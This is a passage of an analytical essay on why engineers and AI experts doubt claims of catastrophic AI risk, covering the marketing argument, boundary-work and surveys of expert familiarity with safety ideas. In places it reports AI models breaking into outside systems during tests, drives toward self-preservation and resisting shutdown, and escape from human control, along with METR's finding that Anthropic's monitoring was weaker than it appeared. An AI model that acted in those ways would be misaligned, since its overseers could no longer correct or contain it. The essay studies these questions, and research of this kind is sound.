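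Leaders of the richest companies selling AI have mostly played down fears about it, which counts against the argument that such fears are marketing. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was not at all worried about AGI showing up. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, compared AI to a microwave oven that year. A defender of the marketing argument could answer that Microsoft and Nvidia already have products that sell easily, whereas a young laboratory has to persuade investors that its technology will matter in the future. That is plausible, but it limits the argument to a few firms at an early stage of growth rather than the whole AI industry.

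Altman has changed his emphasis too. By late 2023 he was saying he didn't think people would go extinct. Some critics infer that he used fear while OpenAI needed money and dropped it when reassurance became more profitable. The public record is also consistent with his having changed his mind, or having learned what lawyers and investors prefer to hear.

Many people who warn of catastrophic risk from AI have no stake in an AI company. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, is an academic. Jacob Coxon gave up equity when he resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports his complaint that both of his former employers cared more about beating competitors than about safety, which is unlikely to promote either company.

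Weiss-Blatt answers part of this by arguing that panic is what professional campaigners sell. She points out that in 2021 the Future of Life Institute received 3.5 million of its 4 million euros from Elon Musk's foundation. An advocacy group can have a financial interest in alarm without selling any AI, but this doesn't cover professors who would keep their salaries either way. Raising money from a warning also doesn't show that the warning is false, since groups that campaign against smoking raise money by describing what smoking does.

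The evidence on regulation is mixed. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. Companies trying to frighten governments into regulating them would have welcomed it. The marketing argument fits Anthropic better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Amodei has stood apart from the industry in calling for mandatory government vetting before release, and Anthropic supported SB 53, which California passed in 2025. However, SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens Anthropic and spares small competitors.

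A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, which leaked in October 2026, suggests a more ordinary motive, which is to get one mild national law instead of many strict state ones. Large companies usually lobby this way, and they don't need to invent a catastrophic risk to do it. Inventing one might even work against them, because frightened legislators could choose something stricter. Mowshowitz thought the bill would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose complaints Mowshowitz summarises, objected that the bill also seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block an AI company's systems.

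### What a motive can show

Burglars exist, but a company that makes locks profits when people fear them, so its advertisements may exaggerate how many there are. A sensible customer looks up the crime figures and doesn't take the advertisements as evidence that burglary is a myth.

Suppose an engineer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. The engineer also thinks a company would warn of one 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. After hearing the warning, the engineer should raise the estimate to about 5.6%. If the company were equally likely to warn either way, the estimate should stay at 5%. It should fall only if the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger, and the marketing argument doesn't show that.

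Testimony from a speaker with a motive is weak evidence and gives the listener little reason to change their estimate of the risk. The effect of distrust depends on where the listener's original estimate came from. An engineer who worried only because Amodei sounded worried has no reason left to worry if they distrust him. But an engineer who has read the arguments about alignment, or seen the reports of models breaking into outside systems during tests, still has most of their reasons for concern.

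It is also easy to find an ulterior motive for a decision after it has been made. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei said people could suggest one for each of the costly decisions he listed, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. If delaying a model is marketing and releasing it promptly is greed, nothing the company does could count against the theory. Engineers who complain that nobody can test predictions of doom should be uncomfortable relying on a theory that can't be tested either.

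A better test is whether the speaker gave something up to make the statement. Coxon did, by resigning. An executive who gives a gloomy interview a month before a share sale probably gives up nothing, so the interview deserves less weight, even if the executive is sincere.

### Whether extinction stories distract people

Part of the marketing argument is that extinction stories take attention away from present harms. Unlike the rest of the argument, researchers can test part of this claim without knowing anyone's motives. Gary Marcus relies on it, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made a related point in Lisbon in November 2025. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes her argument that nobody needs an AI that kills everyone in ten years to see that AI is "already killing us today", through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power.

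Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on ordinary people in 2025. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, then asked how concerned the participants were about different dangers. If people had only a fixed amount of worry, those who read about extinction should have become less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation.

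The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but left concern about immediate harms unchanged. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, like the web developers and researchers who have ranked their worries in surveys. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, concludes that the result counts against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which each person has a limited amount of worry to divide among risks.

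Critics of AI companies are usually concerned with how institutions divide limited resources, which the experiments didn't test. People answering a survey can be concerned about everything at once, but a legislature has limited hours, a foundation has a limited budget, and a newspaper can lead with only one story. According to the same review, the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

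The evidence on those larger effects is less direct. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported. Attention to AI's immediate problems had not fallen as talk of existential risk increased, and in some cases it had grown. But both could have risen because AI itself became more important, so this doesn't show how much attention present harms would have received without the talk of existential risk.

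An editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price (2023), a philosopher, responded in *Big Bang, Low Bar* by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Even if the editorial's advice about priorities is sound, a danger that distracts people from present risks could still be real.

### Distrust that makes people more worried

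In 2023 Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists three other Anthropic leaders who signed it. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the same non-profit released a statement against the company.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers' main charges are that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its promises to pause development unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Amodei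 has defended the changed promises as necessary flexibility. He argues that a company has to be at the frontier to raise standards across the industry.

The charge about branding is the marketing argument almost word for word. Weiss-Blatt used it to argue that people should worry less about extinction, and the Center for AI Safety uses it to argue that they should worry more. They reach opposite conclusions because they already disagreed about how powerful AI is. A company that advertises AI's dangers is only a nuisance if the technology is weak, but if it is powerful, a company that knows the dangers and races ahead anyway is dangerous.

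Over 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, and their views on extinction differed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The signatories include Nate Soares, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, Marcus, who thinks it won't, and Thomas Dietterich, who had criticised AI Impacts' survey for its doom-laden questions. The engineers on the list include Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and George Hotz, who founded a self-driving technology company. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed.

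Signers didn't have to believe that AI could escape control, because the text attributes that warning to Anthropic. Pike's or Hotz's signature is therefore evidence that a well-known engineer distrusts the company, but very little evidence of how likely that engineer thinks a catastrophe is. Counting the signatures as 1,000 more people worried about extinction would be the same mistake as counting distrust of Anthropic as disbelief in the danger.

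The marketing argument has another problem. In its August 2026 risk report, which METR reviewed, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low. People who distrust the company have reason to discount this formal reassurance about present models as well as its warnings.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of the claim in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they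 also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If today's models are safe because they are weak, that protection shrinks with each more capable release, which should worry someone who expects models to keep improving. METR's second assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, dealt with the danger that AI speeds up AI research beyond people's control. The reviewers again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

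Some critics distrust METR too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The October review partly supports this argument. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, described their review as "relatively lightweight", and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication. But Anthropic removed nothing, and METR published some unflattering conclusions, so the arrangement didn't prevent criticism.

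Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgment. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that outsiders could disprove, and even a good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned in training to pass it. Cotra takes the danger seriously, but a sceptical engineer could share her complaint. Anthropic said that it redacted parts of METR's November assessment of AI research to remove information that could help competitors. An engineer who trusts neither organisation can't tell whether the missing evidence would make the danger look larger or smaller.

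## The view that doubt defends a profession's authority

People decide whom to believe about AI partly by asking who is qualified to speak, and engineers have a stake in the answer because others usually come to them with questions about computers. An engineer who calls the extinction warnings "science fiction" may partly be defending this role as the expert against philosophers, forecasters and executives who claim to know better what machines will do.

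### Gieryn and the lighthouse engineers

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observed that philosophers had never agreed on what separates science from everything else, yet journal editors and funding bodies drew the line every day. He used *boundary-work* for the way scientists credit science with selected qualities in order to mark some other activity off as non-science. He expected it on three occasions:

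- A profession wants to expand its authority into an area that another profession claims, so it sharpens the contrast between them.
- Members want to exclude rivals within their own field, so they call them amateurs or pseudo-scientists.
- A profession wants to protect its autonomy, so it blames outsiders for the harm its work does.

His main example of expansion is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public money and school time for science. Tyndall faced two obstacles, the clergy and the engineers. The clergy controlled much of education and claimed that national prayers had ended plagues, so he described science as practical and empirical, and supported a proposal to pray for the patients of one hospital and see whether fewer died. The engineers' steam engines and telegraphs seemed to have needed no scientists, so in response to them he described science as theoretical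 and pure, with a value like that of Homer's *Iliad*.

Tyndall also advised the government on lighthouses from 1866. He thought the engineers were closed to new ideas, and they were content to rely on what they already knew. The government took the engineers' advice, and Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882. Gieryn quotes a historian who said these practical men "had a strong emotional case against speculative men of ideas". A programmer who tells an AI theorist to try shipping some software makes much the same case.

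Gieryn saw science as both practical and theoretical, so he did not think Tyndall was lying. Tyndall chose whichever description worked against his current opponent. Changing the standard to suit the opponent is a better sign of boundary-work than rudeness.

### Andrew Ng's letter

Andrew Ng's Halloween 2024 letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, is a clear example of this style. Ng is an AI researcher who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, so his views are not evidence of what ordinary developers think, but many developers learned machine learning from his courses.

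Ng asks why some people who know a lot about AI warn of extinction and of AI "taking over", scenarios he describes as "based less on science than science fiction". He lists incentives for these warnings, such as attracting investors, burdening competitors with regulation and posing as a saviour. He adds that people praised for a mild warning make stronger ones and then feel bound to stay consistent.

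Ng writes almost entirely about the people who warn of catastrophic risk. He asserts that the dangers are unrealistic but gives no reason in the letter why an AI system could not escape control. His argument fits Gieryn's second occasion well, because he concedes that these people are knowledgeable and still places their claims outside science. It may also fit the third, since he objects to laws that would burden developers and says he strongly favours open source.

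Ng then undercuts his own method by writing that anyone's motives are hard to guess and that "arguments based on substantive issues ultimately carry the most weight". He had written about exaggerated fears a year earlier, so one letter about psychology doesn't show that he lacks better arguments.

AI researchers made this distinction long before chatbots. In 2009 a panel of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) says the panel reported scepticism about "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". One of the ideas it doubted was an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. The panel's description left out that the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, had proposed this idea in 1965.

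### Two replies to Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted many replies from technical people. One Hacker News user, areoform, blamed the alarm on "industrial illiteracy" and asked whether the people who believed it had ever tried to make a lightbulb. These remarks question whether those people are qualified to judge, but most of the comment gives practical reasons for doubt. It cites a randomised trial in which AI gave novices no significant advantage at completing core laboratory tasks from start to finish, and a study in which 88 laboratories measured the glow of the same engineered bacteria and got different readings. areoform argues that an AI system can retry a mathematical proof thousands of times, but nobody can safely do that with a pressure vessel.

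Readers can check and dispute these claims. The trial tested novices, so it doesn't show what AI could do for a trained virologist. The spread between the 88 laboratories was small by the standards of biology, as the comment acknowledges. One reply asked about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, since destroying things is generally easier than creating them. Another thanked areoform for being "one of the few grownups in the room", which praises areoform's standing without addressing the claims.

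areoform's comment also doesn't defend the authority of programmers. areoform thinks software people misjudge the physical world because copying a program costs almost nothing and its failures are spread across many users. areoform exempts people who have made physical things from this criticism, but that group leaves out most Hacker News users.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport begins by explaining that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. He thinks the danger lies in a narrow class of agents that companies give hacking tools and few restrictions, then leave running unsupervised for days. He notes that OpenAI had examined tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents and found no high-severity incidents.

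When Newport guesses at why the companies build the dangerous kind of AI, he switches to religious language. He suggests that their leaders follow a "futurist eschatology", want to summon a "digital deity" and see themselves as prophets. This is close to Tyndall's contrast between science and religion. Newport also presents himself as one of many computer scientists "without formal connections to Silicon Valley", which is a claim to be a more trustworthy kind of expert.

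But he wants the companies to stop developing these agents and suggests that Congress might act, so he is not protecting his profession from interference. He doubts that agents built on language models could become superintelligent, though he still thinks they could do enormous harm.

Without the sentences about the speakers, Ng's letter would contain almost no argument against extinction risk, while areoform's comment would lose little. Newport's explanation of agents would remain, but his doubt about superintelligence would rest on a brief remark that language models are more uneven and limited than company publicity suggests.

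### What studies of developer forums counted

A few texts can show what boundary-work looks like but not how common it is. The closest thing to a systematic count is *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers discuss poor AI-made code and text. The researchers examined 1,154 posts from 15 documents and labelled 978 of them with at least one theme. The most common theme was the structural causes of slop (256 posts), followed by AI's limitations (227) and ways to reduce slop (226).

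Sarcastic scepticism came fourth, with 155 posts, or about one in six of those labelled. Gieryn thought sarcasm worth studying as one of the devices people use to build professional ideologies. In these posts it appeared most often alongside comments on structural causes or AI's limitations, so sarcastic posts often gave a reason for their scepticism. The posts were about code quality, though, and developers may use sarcasm differently when discussing extinction.

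*How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) examines the community around Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The community's discussions of AI were mostly about setting up, running and repairing the tools. One topic, with 664 entries, covered coding agents that failed partway through a task, and another, with 615, covered which files an AI model could access when editing. People go to such a forum to fix their editor, so their silence about larger questions is weak evidence that they don't think about them.

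Hacker News has more general discussion, but its users are negative about most things. Dubach used language models to classify about 32,000 posts in *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, and the negative majority included routine criticism of technology and doubts about announcements. A scornful thread about extinction may therefore be typical of the site. Such threads are also easy to find. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* describes Zach Perkel's analysis of 24,910 posts that reached the site's top ten between January 2019 and August 2025, a period when interest in AI grew about tenfold.

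Researchers at the University of Rochester analysed 33,912 Reddit comments from roughly the first six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and found the tech community more strongly divided about AI than the general public. A profession defending its authority should look more united than that, although the comments concerned AI in general and are now more than three years old.

None of these researchers separated claims about extinction from claims about who is qualified to discuss it. Someone could do so by labelling each sentence in a random sample of sceptical comments. They would also need to label comments on an ordinary subject, such as a new database, to learn how often programmers question one another's competence anyway.

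### The safety field's own boundaries

People who warn about AI do boundary-work too. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, according to Field. In his 2021 survey of sceptical arguments, he borrows the language used about climate denial. He uses "AI risk denial" to mean doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", and he compares the industry's reassurances with those of tobacco companies.

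Climate scientists, however, can compare their models with more than a century of temperature measurements. Nobody has a similar record for superintelligent AI, and researchers' estimates of the risk range from zero to more than 50%. Yampolskiy partly accepts this difference. He uses "pure denialism" only for people who see no danger in existing systems, and describes doubt about superintelligence as scepticism because the evidence is weaker. But much of the consensus he cites is among AI safety researchers, many of whom entered the field because they were already worried about AI.

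He also judges who is qualified to discuss AI risk. He calls most AI researchers the "wrong experts", comparing them to someone who knows all about cement but may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. He complains that debates about AI safety take web developers seriously, and cites Maciej Cegłowski as an example. He lists Cegłowski's argument from Slavic pessimism among those "so weak they are not worth describing", but that argument is about the software industry's poor record and deserved an answer.

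However, when critics object that many safety researchers don't write code, Yampolskiy replies that people can understand the danger of biological weapons without working in a laboratory. areoform holds almost the opposite, that people who haven't done such work badly misjudge it. Yampolskiy's two positions can be consistent if the relevant training is in AI safety, but then his own field decides who is qualified. He suggests that an intelligent person who studied the best literature on AI risk would almost certainly be convinced, which implies that anyone who still disagrees is ignorant.

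Field also makes the climate comparison, and asked AI experts whether they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence". Experts who know these terms have some familiarity with the arguments, but they may also belong to the community that coined them.

The boundary also affects which problems count as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider defining the field as any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They think many safety researchers would agree with that definition but don't follow it in practice. The field tends to leave out work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, even though it fits the definition. An engineer who worries mainly about one of those harms may therefore seem not to care about safety.

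Safety researchers have also built their own credentials. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field with its own training programmes, funders and places to publish. To join the Alignment Forum, an online research venue, writers must earn "significant trust" from existing members, even if they already work in alignment. David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine-learning venues. One reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

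Alignment researchers had some good reasons to set up on their own. Krueger says that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", so universities had kept the field at a distance first. Conferences also take months to publish work, which may be out of date by then. Transformer, which published the criticism, discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the field's largest funders, so it had some reason to be gentle.

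Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the same community. They looked at its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, according to a talk summary from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. They argue that the community's ideas stay in public debate because its members work across industry, universities and policy organisations. This account of how the ideas gained influence would hold whether the ideas were right or wrong. So would a similar account of the views of programmers, who have their own forums, heroes and ways of deciding who counts as a real engineer.

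### Threatened work

Boundary-work concerns a profession's authority, but developers might doubt the risk for a simpler reason, which is that AI is taking over their work. A developer might deny that AI is powerful because the possibility is frightening, or might resent the people who keep saying that it is. Seth Baum, a risk researcher quoted by Yampolskiy, suggests that people may reject even true information about superintelligence because it threatens their sense of worth.

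AI does threaten some software engineers' professional identity. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes "craft identity disruption" among people who make software, and found it more prominent among engineers, testers and architects. One participant said that "being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was", but the job had become writing prompts and reading the results. Another asked about AI-made work, "Can I stand behind it once it has made it?"

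But these people are upset because AI can do the part of the job they valued, which means they accept that it is powerful. Job loss also came first among the AI risks that worried web developers, and someone who expects a machine to take their job already believes it is quite capable. If they still don't rank extinction high, they must doubt a later step in the argument rather than AI's present abilities. For example, they may doubt that a system that writes excellent code would ever resist its owners.

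Self-interest doesn't clearly favour denial either. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, argued in January that programming had "changed forever", whatever happened to the AI companies. Willison (2026), in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, agreed, warning that developers who think AI is useless are taking a serious risk with their careers. He was also glad that someone had been "brave enough" to say so, which suggests that programmers who praise AI risk disapproval from their peers. Such peer pressure could sustain doubt even when doubt is bad for a career. But the two men were discussing whether AI is useful, and a developer can find it very useful without expecting it to cause a catastrophe.

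A threatened profession might even have reason to exaggerate the danger, because a frightened public could slow the technology down. One commenter on Newport's essay, who does creative work, complained that nobody had voted for artists' work to be stolen or for the species to be erased. Borretti, the programmer who went from optimism to alarm, lists software engineering under the heading "Control" among the subjects on which his views changed. Two examples prove little, but they show that losing one's craft to a machine can lead a person to accept the warnings as well as to doubt them.

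Resentment is a more plausible result of the threat than denial. A developer who blames the AI companies for spoiling a good job may dismiss whatever their staff say, including warnings about extinction. This resentment would be hard to distinguish from ordinary distrust of the companies, except that it should be strongest among people whose work has changed most. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) mentions an earlier study of 11 engineers at one company, in which seniority influenced how they adjusted their professional identity to AI. Reactions to AI may therefore differ among engineers, but interviews about identity don't measure opinions about catastrophic risk.

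### What would count against the explanation

Almost any disagreement between experts can be described as boundary-work, so the label is little help in deciding who is right. Astronomers who reject astrology are protecting their authority, but they are also right that astrology is false. In another of Gieryn's cases, anatomists in Edinburgh in the early 1800s kept out the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. The philosopher William Hamilton demanded that George Combe, the leading phrenologist, name one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on the theory. Combe compared himself to Galileo and told the public to judge for themselves.

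The anatomists had reputations and university posts to protect, which explains some of their zeal, but phrenology was still wrong. Hamilton had tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum was larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was only an "estimative" science.

If boundary-work explains engineers' doubt, that doubt must depend on who makes the argument. A researcher could show developers the same argument for catastrophic risk, telling half that a respected systems programmer wrote it and the other half that a philosopher did. If both groups found it equally unconvincing, professional authority would have little to do with their doubt. A difference would be harder to interpret, because a programmer may know more than a philosopher about some parts of the argument.

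The explanation also predicts that doubters will dismiss the people who make the claim as well as the claim itself. Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software engineering, does the opposite in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. He has read all of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on rationality, which run to a million words. He sets out the routes to extinction fairly and rejects several common objections, including that someone would just turn the AI off. He is conflicted, but in the end his intuition is that the scenario is "too silly to credit". He still insists that the believers have "earned the right to be treated as sincere".

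The explanation would also be weaker if doubters applied their standards consistently. Some say that only people who build software can judge what it will do. By that standard, they should give no weight to a psychologist or philosopher who finds the danger absurd, and some weight to an experienced programmer, such as Borretti, who becomes alarmed. If they instead welcome the psychologist's opinion and decide that the programmer was never a serious engineer, they are choosing their standard to fit their conclusion, as Tyndall did.

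## The view that doubt comes from unfamiliarity with the risk arguments

Many safety researchers think doubters have never encountered the real arguments. On this view, an engineer who dismisses AI catastrophe is picturing something like *The Terminator*, a film in which machines turn on humanity, and would worry more after reading what specialists write. Field suggests this explanation for doubt among AI experts, having found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned.

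A person who has never heard an argument is more likely to be undecided than doubtful. Most web developers in the 2025 Devographics survey were neutral about existential risk, which fits unfamiliarity. Confident doubt makes more sense in someone who has heard an oversimplified version of the argument and rejected it as silly. When Field asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that AGI would "develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies". The serious arguments don't rely on this misconception.

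### What AI experts knew

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10% answered. Most of the people invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. Every respondent was supposed to have a research publication, graduate training or work experience in machine learning, so the results describe AI specialists rather than software engineers in general.

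Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table gives the share who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
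| Instrumental convergence | The pull of very different goals toward the same subgoals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which programs learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how variables depend on one another | 41% |
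| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data | 43% |

Instrumental convergence matters most here, because the argument that AI systems would resist human control relies on it. It is the idea that systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. For instance, a system that schedules deliveries and one that proves theorems would both fail at their tasks if somebody switched them off. Field writes in the paper's abstract that only 21% of experts had heard of the idea, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

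People can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. So at least about 14% accepted something like the idea but were unfamiliar with the term. Similarly, 43% were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", although many of them presumably do it whenever they train a model.

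### Tools and agents

Field found that the experts' opinions tended to fall into two outlooks. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could simply turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. Experts who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

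The second group knew more of the safety terms. But the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, and people with the agent outlook were less likely to work in engineering. Field's explanation is that they care more about future systems than existing ones. A sceptic could just as easily argue that worry comes from unfamiliarity with how AI works.

The link between knowledge and concern is also weaker than Field's conclusion suggests. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect negative one, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But that 15% is only three or four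 people, because just 23% of the sample knew the term that well.

A handful of safety researchers may account for much of the link between knowledge and worry. Their average scores on the nine opinion statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. They knew the safety terms better than anyone else and were by far the most worried. Seven such people could produce a weak correlation across the sample even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among the other experts.

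### Whether reading causes worry

Even a strong correlation between reading about AI safety and worrying about AI wouldn't show that reading makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read. Suppose that 30 out of 100 researchers worry about AI for reasons unrelated to the literature, such as having worried colleagues. Suppose also that 18 of those 30 read about AI safety, that only 7 of the other 70 do, and that the reading changes nobody's mind. A survey would still find that 72% of readers were worried (18 out of 25), compared with 16% of non-readers (12 out of 75).

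Joining a community can also make someone both more familiar with the risk arguments and more likely to believe them. Someone who takes up an AI safety fellowship learns the vocabulary and spends months among people who think the danger is serious, so it would be hard to tell whether what they learned or the people around them changed their mind.

Field warned that scepticism about AI safety "could be catastrophic", but also that too much alarm could do harm. These concerns don't affect the numbers, but they may have influenced how Field interpreted them.

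The survey also included a better test, in which Field gave each expert one of four short texts at random, so worried people couldn't choose the alarming ones. Three texts, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned about advanced technology. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions afterwards moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance.

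Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each text also took less than five minutes to read. The result is evidence that a short introduction won't convert most doubters, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a book.

In AI Impacts' much larger survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of the risk than other researchers, which also suggests that familiarity makes a modest difference at most.

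### When researchers hear the arguments

In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and tried explaining the arguments to them in person. This was months before ChatGPT appeared, so the researchers' views are now mainly of historical interest. Field later drew the opinion statements in Field's survey from 42 of these conversations.

Gates presented two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. For each argument, 55 of the 97 researchers said at some point that it was valid.

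Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, yet 30 of the 55 people who accepted the first argument had not, and those who had were only a little more likely to accept it. Many newcomers agreed within a single conversation, and some people who already knew the subject did not. Those who objected often said that companies would test their systems, people would supervise them, or nobody would give an AI such a badly designed goal. These are objections to the argument itself, and several resemble the ones software engineers make.

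Gates wrote to most of the participants again five or six months later. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. None of the 13 people who had expressed some interest in working on alignment during the interviews reported any new action.

The follow-up didn't measure which way people's beliefs had moved. People who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had accepted it, so some of those who reported one may have meant only that the conversation was interesting. Gates also skipped some questions when a participant seemed uninterested, and had no comparison group. The interviews do show that many AI researchers would take the arguments seriously once somebody explained them, but agreeing that an argument is valid is a much weaker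 position than expecting a catastrophe.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offers a more recent example. In March 2026 the safety researcher Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares compared the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

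The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
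|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their risk estimates the most, as the unfamiliarity explanation predicts. It also predicts that people who knew a lot would have arrived more worried than people who knew little, but familiarity had no significant relationship with estimates before the event. Afterwards, the people who knew least tended to give the highest estimates.

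Both results may depend on who attended. Someone who knows little about AI risk but attends a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is probably more open to the idea than most people who know as little. The study had no comparison group, and people answered straight after hearing a persuasive speaker who was also one of its authors. The newcomers also became much more confident in their estimates after about an hour. A good talk by a sceptic might have moved them just as far in the other direction, so their reaction shows only that they were persuadable.

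### Eight weeks of argument

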